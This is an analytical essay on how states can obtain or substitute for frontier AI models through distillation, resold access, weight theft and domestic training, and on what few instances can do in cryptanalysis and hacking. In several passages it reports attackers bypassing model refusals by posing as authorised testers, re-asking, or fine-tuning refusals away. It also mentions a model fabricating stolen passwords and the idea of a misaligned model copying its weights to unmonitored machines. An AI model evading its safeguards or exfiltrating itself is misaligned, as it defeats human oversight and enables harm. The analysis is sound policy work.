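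In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic then alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says the alleged campaign targeted software engineering and the reasoning needed for long tasks. Alibaba had no comment. It did not reply to the Chinese state-run Global Times either, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

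In September Anthropic published larger figures and accused SenseTime too, along with six other labs. It gave these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
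| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages assume "May to July" means all 92 days. Alibaba's total covers some of the same weeks as the June letter, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller of American models behind a shell company. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

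The US government made its own accusation that month in a joint advisory (2026) from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the country's civilian cyber defence agency. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used developers' ordinary interfaces, cloud providers, services that hide who is asking, and a grey market of proxies, and allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. Spreading their requests this way made it harder for any one provider to notice.

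The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They are more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness would not mean that the government ordered the campaign or received the resulting model, though it could presumably get the model by asking.

Part of the advisory is hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release that January. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but then the period they give is wrong. The error doesn't disprove the campaign, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

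The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July the Commerce Ministry said they lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory without answering the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

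### How much does distillation explain?

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei estimated that distillation can bring China's best models "to within a few months of the US frontier", but he did not think it could bring them level. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so in his view it lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would normally allow.

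Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, calls the campaign against distillation largely "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. Lambert, who supports open models, complains that Anthropic has shared "minimal technical evidence" and argues that if its technology is as powerful as it says, it should be able to secure its own service. He also writes that training AI models "is not magic", which suggests that competent labs can make considerable progress without copying anyone.

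Anthropic published much more detail two months after Lambert wrote this. But counting exchanges measures how much copying took place, not how much it improved the student model. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the transcripts and comparing the results, which the Chinese labs could do but outsiders can't.

The three US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its open-weight model, Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. A few weeks is too short to train a model of that size from scratch, so Moonshot must have built most of K3 beforehand and used any Fable transcripts for later fine-tuning. Moonshot could have used transcripts from older models earlier. The Commerce Ministry also cites the short gaps between American and Chinese releases in its defence.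 These gaps are good evidence that Chinese labs do much of the work themselves, but a lab can still fine-tune a nearly finished model on a rival's answers in a few weeks.

The disagreement over how much Chinese labs depend on distillation has little bearing on the premise that capable states will get a substitute. If the labs depend on it heavily, China has a substitute for as long as they can reach American models, and if they don't, China can build one anyway. The disagreement matters more for how far behind China would fall if the copying stopped.

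A lab can't distill a model it can't query. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public, though it may simply have missed them. Lambert points out that users of the chat service Discord got unauthorised access to Mythos during its most restricted test. But a few unauthorised users probably couldn't produce the millions of exchanges seen in these campaigns.

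Safeguards can also make copying less useful. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. One developer's precautions may therefore achieve little while another sells a similar model with fewer precautions. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

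### Using the original through a middleman

A government may not need a copy of a model's weights if it can use the model through the developer's own service. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, but resellers open accounts under false identities and pass along their customers' requests. Other users hide their location with a VPN, a service that makes their traffic seem to come from elsewhere.

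This access has helped state-linked users spy and build military planning software. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had used Claude in its operations, and connects the group to the state-backed hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. In another case, a researcher with links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and later changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran a separate model on an internal network.

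These users get the actual model as soon as any other customer does, but with its safeguards in place, and they can't modify it or count on keeping it. For example, a researcher planning bird flu experiments could use only Anthropic's weakest models because the stronger ones blocked the work. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

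A government also reveals to the developer what it is working on. Anthropic knows about these cases because it could examine the traffic, and it shared its findings with the authorities. An army would be unwise to rely on a model whose American developer can read its requests and cut it off in a war. But Anthropic's report covers only the users it caught, so it probably misses the ones who hide best.

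A determined user can recover quickly from a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with military connections, covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. The platform had also begun using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

A ban also doesn't undo finished work. Before Anthropic banned a weapons-engineering group in northern Yemen, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. A government that wants only a piece of software or a single discovery may need just a few weeks of access.

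### What weights give a thief, and what they don't

The Yemeni group got a lasting tool without having the weights. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, but may learn little about how to make the next one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written list of motives for theft, Dave Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but not much of the research behind it. If the developer had trained the model on internal documents, however, the thief might be able to get the secrets by asking the model for them. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets already.

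He doubts that a stolen model would make much money. A state such as Russia could not serve it to paying customers as cheaply as OpenAI can, because it lacks the chips and the scale. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but he isn't sure they would be worth that much if free models are only a couple of months behind. A hacktivist might publish the weights on principle, but a state probably would not, because the developer could prove the theft, for example by having trained the model to respond to a secret passphrase.

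Other motives for theft are stronger. A thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons work. In a race between states, the most relevant motive is to get a model that its developer has not released. Banerjee imagines a future GPT-8, used only inside OpenAI, that speeds up AI research fivefold. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much and perhaps overtake the leader. He also raises the possibility that a misaligned model could copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors.

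For a government that wants to keep building its own models, stealing the research may be more useful than stealing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It reports that for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is three halvings in two years, so a lab using two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing power for the same result. Stealing the newer methods could save it most of that computing power.

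Insights about training are harder to contain than weights, since any researcher who knows a training trick could accidentally reveal it at a conference. The experts RAND consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the least capable.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information their work requires. The strictest levels may involve vetting to government standards, shielded rooms, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights would, because research depends on sharing ideas. But they think ordinary precautions can substantially reduce the risk.

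A state that steals only know-how must still train a model, which takes chips, data, engineers and several months. But the know-how will also help it build the next one.

### Training at home and using domestic models

A government has the most control over a model trained at home. It has the weights and the people who understand them, and it can leave out the safeguards and keep the model secret. No foreign company can monitor or withdraw the model.

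The main constraint is computing power. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than America's unless it gets American chips, including smuggled ones. Matching an existing model later is easier than surpassing it. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a lab with a quarter of the leader's computing power could match today's model in about 16 months without stealing anything. This is only a rough estimate of how long a chip shortage alone might hold a country back, because the lab would have to find or learn the improved methods and the trend may have changed since 2023. Distillation and stolen know-how could shorten the wait.

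Chinese companies also use American models more directly, to do engineering work on competing models. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research new architectures, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

Most officials will not train a model and can use what domestic companies offer. There is little public evidence of how much they do this. The best of it emerged when Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been silently forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers as training data. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

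Some people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek were using Claude, at least in part, and sending sensitive material to an American company. One user, who was probably connected to the Chinese army, thought Kimi was analysing camera footage from Chengdu to judge whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a case-management system for a city police force thought they were using DeepSeek, as did an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency.

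These cases confirm that security services and their contractors turn to Chinese commercial models for real work. They are poor evidence that those models are good enough, because the companies forwarded the requests to Claude, which answered them. The cases don't prove that the models are inadequate either, since the companies may have forwarded the requests mainly to collect training data.

### A substitute is easier to get than the same model

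The claim that a capable state will get a substitute is well supported in China's case. Chinese companies can copy American models remotely, they have strong researchers of their own, and blocking any one source would leave the others. Many government tasks, such as sorting surveillance footage or writing ordinary software, also don't need the best model.

It is much harder to show that China would get the same model at the same time without publication. Only stealing the weights would give it everything that publication does, and no state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Resold access is available just as soon, but it comes with safeguards and monitoring by an American company. Models that China distills or trains itself usually arrive later and may be worse at the long tasks that matter most in hacking and research. Publishing a model would therefore still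 give China some extra months of private, unrestricted use.

The gap is wider for a model that its developer does not sell at all. Outsiders cannot buy an account or distil the model, so a state has to steal the weights or build something comparable itself. If Banerjee is right that unreleased models are the most worth stealing, the claim that states will get comparable models anyway is weakest for those models.

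It is also weaker for countries with less of an AI industry. The Russian operator was relying on a Chinese company that was secretly relying on an American one. A government in that position can lose access if either company cuts it off, so it has more to gain from a published model than China does.

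## How much can a government do with a few instances?

A government that obtains a powerful model still needs chips to run it, and how much it can do with a few depends on the work. A few instances may be enough for work that produces a reusable result, such as finding a software flaw, breaking a cipher or designing a weapon, because the model has to succeed only once. Other work, such as reading a whole population's messages, running many break-ins at once or speeding up AI research, has an effect only while the model is running, and the effect grows with the number of instances.

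### One cluster runs many instances

Nathan Lambert's guess on Interconnects of a hundred H100 chips at $10,000 a day works out to roughly $4 per chip per hour. A model with eight trillion parameters needs that many chips mainly to hold its weights. A hundred H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 8 terabytes in total, which the weights would fill completely at 8 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the weights would leave 4 terabytes free. Smaller models need fewer chips. Kimi K3, for example, reportedly needs about 64.

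All the instances on such a cluster share one copy of the weights. To write the next token, each chip reads its part of the weights from memory, and it can apply what it has just read to hundreds of separate tasks before reading on. An instance needs memory of its own only for a record of the text it has handled so far. Suppose this record takes up 20 gigabytes on a long task. The free memory then has room for

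4,000 gigabytes ÷ 20 gigabytes = 200 instances,

at about $50 a day each. An H100 can read its whole memory about 40 times a second, and each pass adds one token to every task. Real systems are slower, so suppose each instance writes 20 tokens a second. The whole cluster would write 4,000 tokens a second, or about 350 million a day.

These estimates are rough, but they mean a government can't really have just "a few instances" of a frontier model. The smallest cluster that can hold the model will probably run a couple of hundred instances, for less than $4 million a year.

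A government would also need software that lets the model use tools and keep track of a long job. Lambert suspects that Anthropic built special software for this with Mythos, and a thief who copied only the weights would not have it. But free alternatives exist, and attackers have already used them against a government.

### Findings that only have to be made once

The best-documented example of a reusable finding is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or program comes from its supposed sender). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, working with Mythos Preview, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours. The work cost roughly $100,000 at customer prices.

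HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice could use it for an attack, but they did not know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Mythos found such a symmetry, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security but remove much of the efficiency that was the reason for using HAWK. Leiden University, one of the institutions behind HAWK, confirmed the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

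The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several instances worked on the mathematics together. One of them dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

In a second project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The model generated about a billion tokens over roughly a week, again for about $100,000. On the assumptions above, one cluster could generate that many in three days for about $30,000. A government with one cluster could therefore run dozens of projects of this size a year.

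Neither result threatens anyone today. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the AES attack works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling and requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Anthropic also reports practical attacks on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA and 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, but only small gains against several other algorithms. The costs above are also for projects that worked. If only one project in twenty produced something an intelligence agency could use, each success would cost about $2 million at Anthropic's prices, which many governments would still pay to read a rival's messages.

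*Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, observes that the model's attack on HAWK combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The cryptographer expects public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, to offer AI more opportunities than ciphers such as AES, because it depends on a handful of mathematical problems that relatively few people have studied closely.

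The same post argues that checking results has become the bottleneck, because models produce many findings that look right but are wrong. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers a key from the weakened version that the designers published as a challenge. The AES attack is too slow to run, so two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. More instances would not have helped them much. A large signals intelligence agency employs people who can do this, but a small state with a stolen model may not.

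Weapon designs are harder still to check. A model might produce one with very little computing power, but a government would have to build and test it, which takes laboratories, materials and time. A few instances may therefore be enough to produce a design, but the government could still be far from having a weapon.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and called these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement the same day that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".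 Both statements can be true, since a threat that is not immediate still matters to military and intelligence systems, which hold secrets that must stay safe for decades.

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that nobody has revealed which standards are affected or whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several widely used methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that it does not say anyone has broken them.

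Many people confused these weaknesses with an attack that Anthropic had published two days before the NSA's warning, but Anthropic says the two are unrelated. The published attack is a theoretical one on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that outside cryptographers found it would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

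A way to break encryption would be worth more to a state than to almost anyone else, because states have been saving other people's encrypted messages for years. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this in the hope of reading the messages later. Switching to a better cipher doesn't protect messages a rival has already recorded. (Breaking a signature scheme such as HAWK would let an attacker forge signatures, not read old messages.) The switch is also slow, so a rival that found a way to break encryption today might be able to use it for years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching by mid-2027, while an executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

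The episode is weaker evidence about how many instances are needed, because the companies have not disclosed how much computing power they used. The discoveries could have taken one cluster or a large share of a data centre. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a rival with a comparable model could find some too, although the companies have not said whether they found the same ones.

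### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Software flaws usually stay useful to an attacker for less time than cipher breaks, because the maker can repair a flaw once somebody reports it. Until then, the same flaw may let an attacker into every computer that runs the program. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

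Finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, are separate skills. The research group Epoch AI reviews the evidence for both in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that let an attacker run any program on the target machine, but Mythos Preview often could.

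The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also gave out up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already checked its code with other AI tools.

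If spending matters as much as the model, searching all the world's important software takes a great many instances, and defenders have to do something close to that. A government that wants to get into one foreign ministry needs only one usable flaw in something the ministry runs. Once someone has found a flaw, a few instances can write the exploit, a task at which Mythos clearly improved. A small cluster is therefore much more useful to an attacker than to a defender.

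Simulated attacks also suggest that one cluster can do a lot. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was significantly better at attacks with many steps. It completed the entire attack in a simulation called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. Another simulation allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which the cluster described above could generate in about seven hours. However, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

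### What state hackers already do with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report treats semi-autonomous attacks by states as having happened, whereas the previous edition discussed AI hacking mostly as a hypothetical.

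An attack on Taiwan in July 2026 is the clearest example of how few instances a break-in can take. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts findings by Dream, an Israeli security firm, that up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. The agents then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers had built their tool from two free agent frameworks, and got around the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test. A cluster running 200 instances could, in principle, carry out 25 such operations at once.

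Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than those using Claude or ChatGPT, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal use of their products. The same reasoning applies to any model that a government runs on its own computers, where no developer can see the requests.

The Taiwanese case supports part of this argument. Dream could not determine which model the attackers used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack without naming a culprit. But Dream could reconstruct much of what the agents did, because using a private model does not erase the traces intruders leave on the victim's network. Investigators can also identify a group from its servers and companies. In August 2026, for instance, the US Justice Department seized domains used by a contractor group whose parent company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and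 the Chinese army. Running a model privately mainly deprives defenders of early warning, since a developer can sometimes see an attack while the attacker is still planning it.

The best state hackers were breaking into networks long before they had language models, so they may gain less from one than a beginner would. The contractor group had been running an automated scanning platform since 2018. Taiwan counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024, before attacks like the one in July. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but did not see it find an entirely new class of flaw. An agency that already employs elite researchers would therefore be adding to skills it already has.

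Still, elite researchers are scarce, and more of them would be useful. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models did a year's worth of its penetration testing in under three weeks. TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that tracks hackers, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. This suggests that skilled groups find the models worth using, though it doesn't prove that the models caused all of the increase. As defenders fix more flaws, agencies will also lose some of the ones they were saving, and may need AI just to replace them.

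A small cluster probably helps most where a government has competent hackers but not many of them. At less than $4 million a year, it could change what such a government can do. These governments also have fewer ways than China to get a frontier model that its developer withholds. The premise that capable states will get the model anyway is therefore strongest for the states that may gain least from a small cluster.

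### Work that needs many more chips

A government needs far more chips if it wants a continuous effect on a large scale. The following estimates use the same cluster as before, in which 100 H100 chips run 200 instances and cost $10,000 a day. For surveillance, they assume that each person writes 3,000 tokens of messages a day and that a cluster can read 100,000 tokens a second. A model reads much faster than it writes because it can process a long stretch of text in one pass.

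| Work | H100 chips | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 break-ins at once, with eight instances each | 100 | $10,000 |
| Reading every message in a country of 9 million people | 300 | $30,000 |
| Reading every message in a country of 1.4 billion people | 49,000 | $4.9 million |
| Running a million instances | 500,000 | $50 million |
| Running fifty million instances | 25 million | $2.5 billion |

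The surveillance figures show that a small dictatorship could need surprisingly few chips, though still hundreds of instances. They cover only a quick reading of each message, and a model that had to reason about what people meant, or analyse video, would need many times more computing power. A government would more likely use a cheap model to sort the messages and a better one to examine those that look suspicious. It doesn't need a stolen frontier model for that, so keeping the best weights secret would do little to prevent this kind of surveillance.

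A country's standing in AI research depends on how many chips it has compared with its rivals. A million instances could do a great deal of research, but a competitor with ten million would probably still pull ahead. The instances also have to share chips with the experiments they design. A cipher break, however, works just as well for a country with a thousandth of its rival's computing power.

China is at a large disadvantage in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, enough for roughly 160,000 instances on the assumptions above. In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. According to Epoch AI's figures, the world's largest data centre in August 2024 had about as much computing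 power as the Inner Mongolia site, and the record has doubled every seven months since then.

The gap between the largest sites could widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have the computing power of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, but if the record kept doubling at the same rate, it would more than quadruple by then, and Horinger's share of it would fall to about 3 per cent. Huawei also has trouble making enough chips, partly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

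China can spread instances over many sites, so one data centre doesn't show the country's full capacity. But the comparison suggests that a stolen model would not by itself let China match American companies at automated research. Computing capacity would barely limit cryptography or hacking projects that need a hundred chips, since Horinger alone could hold about 800 such clusters.

### When better answers take more computing power

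Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that weights could become less valuable to a thief. When Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered the future of AI, developers seemed to be getting less from larger training runs and more from letting models think for longer. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggested that

effective growth = growth in training compute + 0.7 × growth in inference compute,

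where each kind of growth is a number of tenfold steps. Using 100 times as much inference compute on a task is two steps, which count as 1.4 steps of training. That is about the same improvement as training with 25 times as much computing power.

If the developer reached that improvement by spending 25 times as much on training, a thief would get it with the weights, and a hundred chips could still run 200 instances. If the improvement came from having the model think 100 times longer, the thief would have to supply the computing power for that thinking, and the same chips could do only as much work as two of the original instances. Ord concludes that securing weights would matter less in the second case, and that open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous.

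In Ord's extreme case, training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while inference keeps growing. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a model like GPT-4, which Ord expects to fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, RAND's figure of $78 million would fall to about $1.2 million after three years.

Developers have since gone beyond that level. Lambert guesses that the leading models of early 2026 had three to five trillion parameters and that Mythos had about twice as many. Ord also allowed for the possibility that developers use long thinking to train the next model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose a move, and DeepMind then trained it to predict the result of the search. Repeating this made the program stronger even without a search. When developers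 train language models in a similar way, some of the results of long thinking end up in the weights, and anyone who steals the weights gets those results without paying for the computation that produced them.

The costs seen in 2026 also limit how far Ord's argument applies to reusable findings. The $100,000 cost of the HAWK attack includes all of Mythos Preview's thinking. If breaking an important cipher cost 100 times as much, a government could easily justify the $10 million. By contrast, reading every message in a country of 1.4 billion people with 100 times as much computing power per message would take nearly five million chips, about 60 times as many as Horinger has.

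Ord notes that extra thinking helps most on long, methodical tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Cryptography and hacking are often tasks of this kind. A developer's larger training run is for all of its users at once, but anyone running a model can use 1,000 times the usual computing power on one hard problem and almost none on the rest. A government with few chips could therefore use them all on a single cipher for months, which few criminals could afford to do.

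## What does public release add, and how soon?

Hardly any criminals or terrorists could steal a frontier model from a well-guarded data centre, and none could afford to train one. If the developer publishes the weights, they can download them. This is the strongest objection to the claim that withholding a model is pointless because states will get it anyway. How much harm release does depends on what the model can do for an attacker with little skill or money, and on how long that attacker would otherwise have waited for somebody to publish a model as good.

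### Removing the safeguards

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, bans accounts that misuse it, and runs classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded model comes without the other two safeguards.

An attacker can undo an open-weight model's refusals by fine-tuning it on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can also weaken the refusals by accident while fine-tuning on harmless data. If the developer later publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it. The warning comes partly from an open-weight developer, since some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

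Attackers may find few safeguards to remove. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published hacking tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI tested later in the year, refused none of its hacking tasks.

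Government testers often switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure the most it can do, but a criminal with an ordinary account gets the version with the safeguards on. An open model that does worse in the tests may therefore be more useful to that criminal than a more capable closed model whose safeguards keep blocking the attack.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model operate hacking tools and decide what to try next. Security teams originally used such frameworks to test their own defences. The one getting the most attention was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’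 in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

Resellers also offer access to closed models, and the NCSC did not say how many attacks used resold access and how many used open weights. If open models were unavailable, some attackers would presumably turn to resellers, although they would depend on accounts that a developer could ban.

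The timing also doesn't show whether an open-weight release started the rise. Moonshot published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in late July, a few weeks before the rise began, but by then attackers also had new frameworks and better closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have started the rise, because its weights only came out in November.

The attacks were unsophisticated. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The frameworks leave obvious signs on a network, so the NCSC may be missing attackers who use AI more quietly.

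Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual review had been less alarming about software flaws. Software makers were fixing far more of them than before, and the Linux kernel project alone had patched over a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two reports are compatible, since an attacker who uses AI to find a forgotten password doesn't need a newly discovered flaw.

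Japan's figures are more dramatic. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. AI may have contributed to many of these breaches, but a count can't show whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

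On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. Finding Artex on a victim's network does not show whether the attacker had connected it to an open model or a closed one.

Many of the best-documented attacks involve closed models, such as the break-ins carried out using Claude that Anthropic reported in November 2025. This is partly because Anthropic can search its own records, whereas Moonshot can't see what people do with copies of Kimi on their own computers. The fact that few attacks have been traced to particular open models is therefore weak evidence that attackers avoid them. TeamT5 connected a surge in attacks to DeepSeek and other open models, but those attackers were Chinese state-affiliated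 groups.

The autumn figures make it likely that cheap AI is helping ordinary attackers, but they do not show how many attacks would have failed, or never started, if nobody had published capable weights.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Tse and colleagues explain that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, so they can respond faster and depend less on a few providers. A bank could search its own code for flaws without showing it to another company. Closed models may also refuse legitimate security work, because a request to test one's own network looks much like a request to attack someone else's.

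Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open-weight models, used such models to fend off attackers in July 2026, according to The Decoder.

But attackers and defenders with the same access may not benefit equally. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that defenders have to guard every way in and also need tools reliable enough to trust inside important systems. Attackers can tolerate a tool that often fails. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

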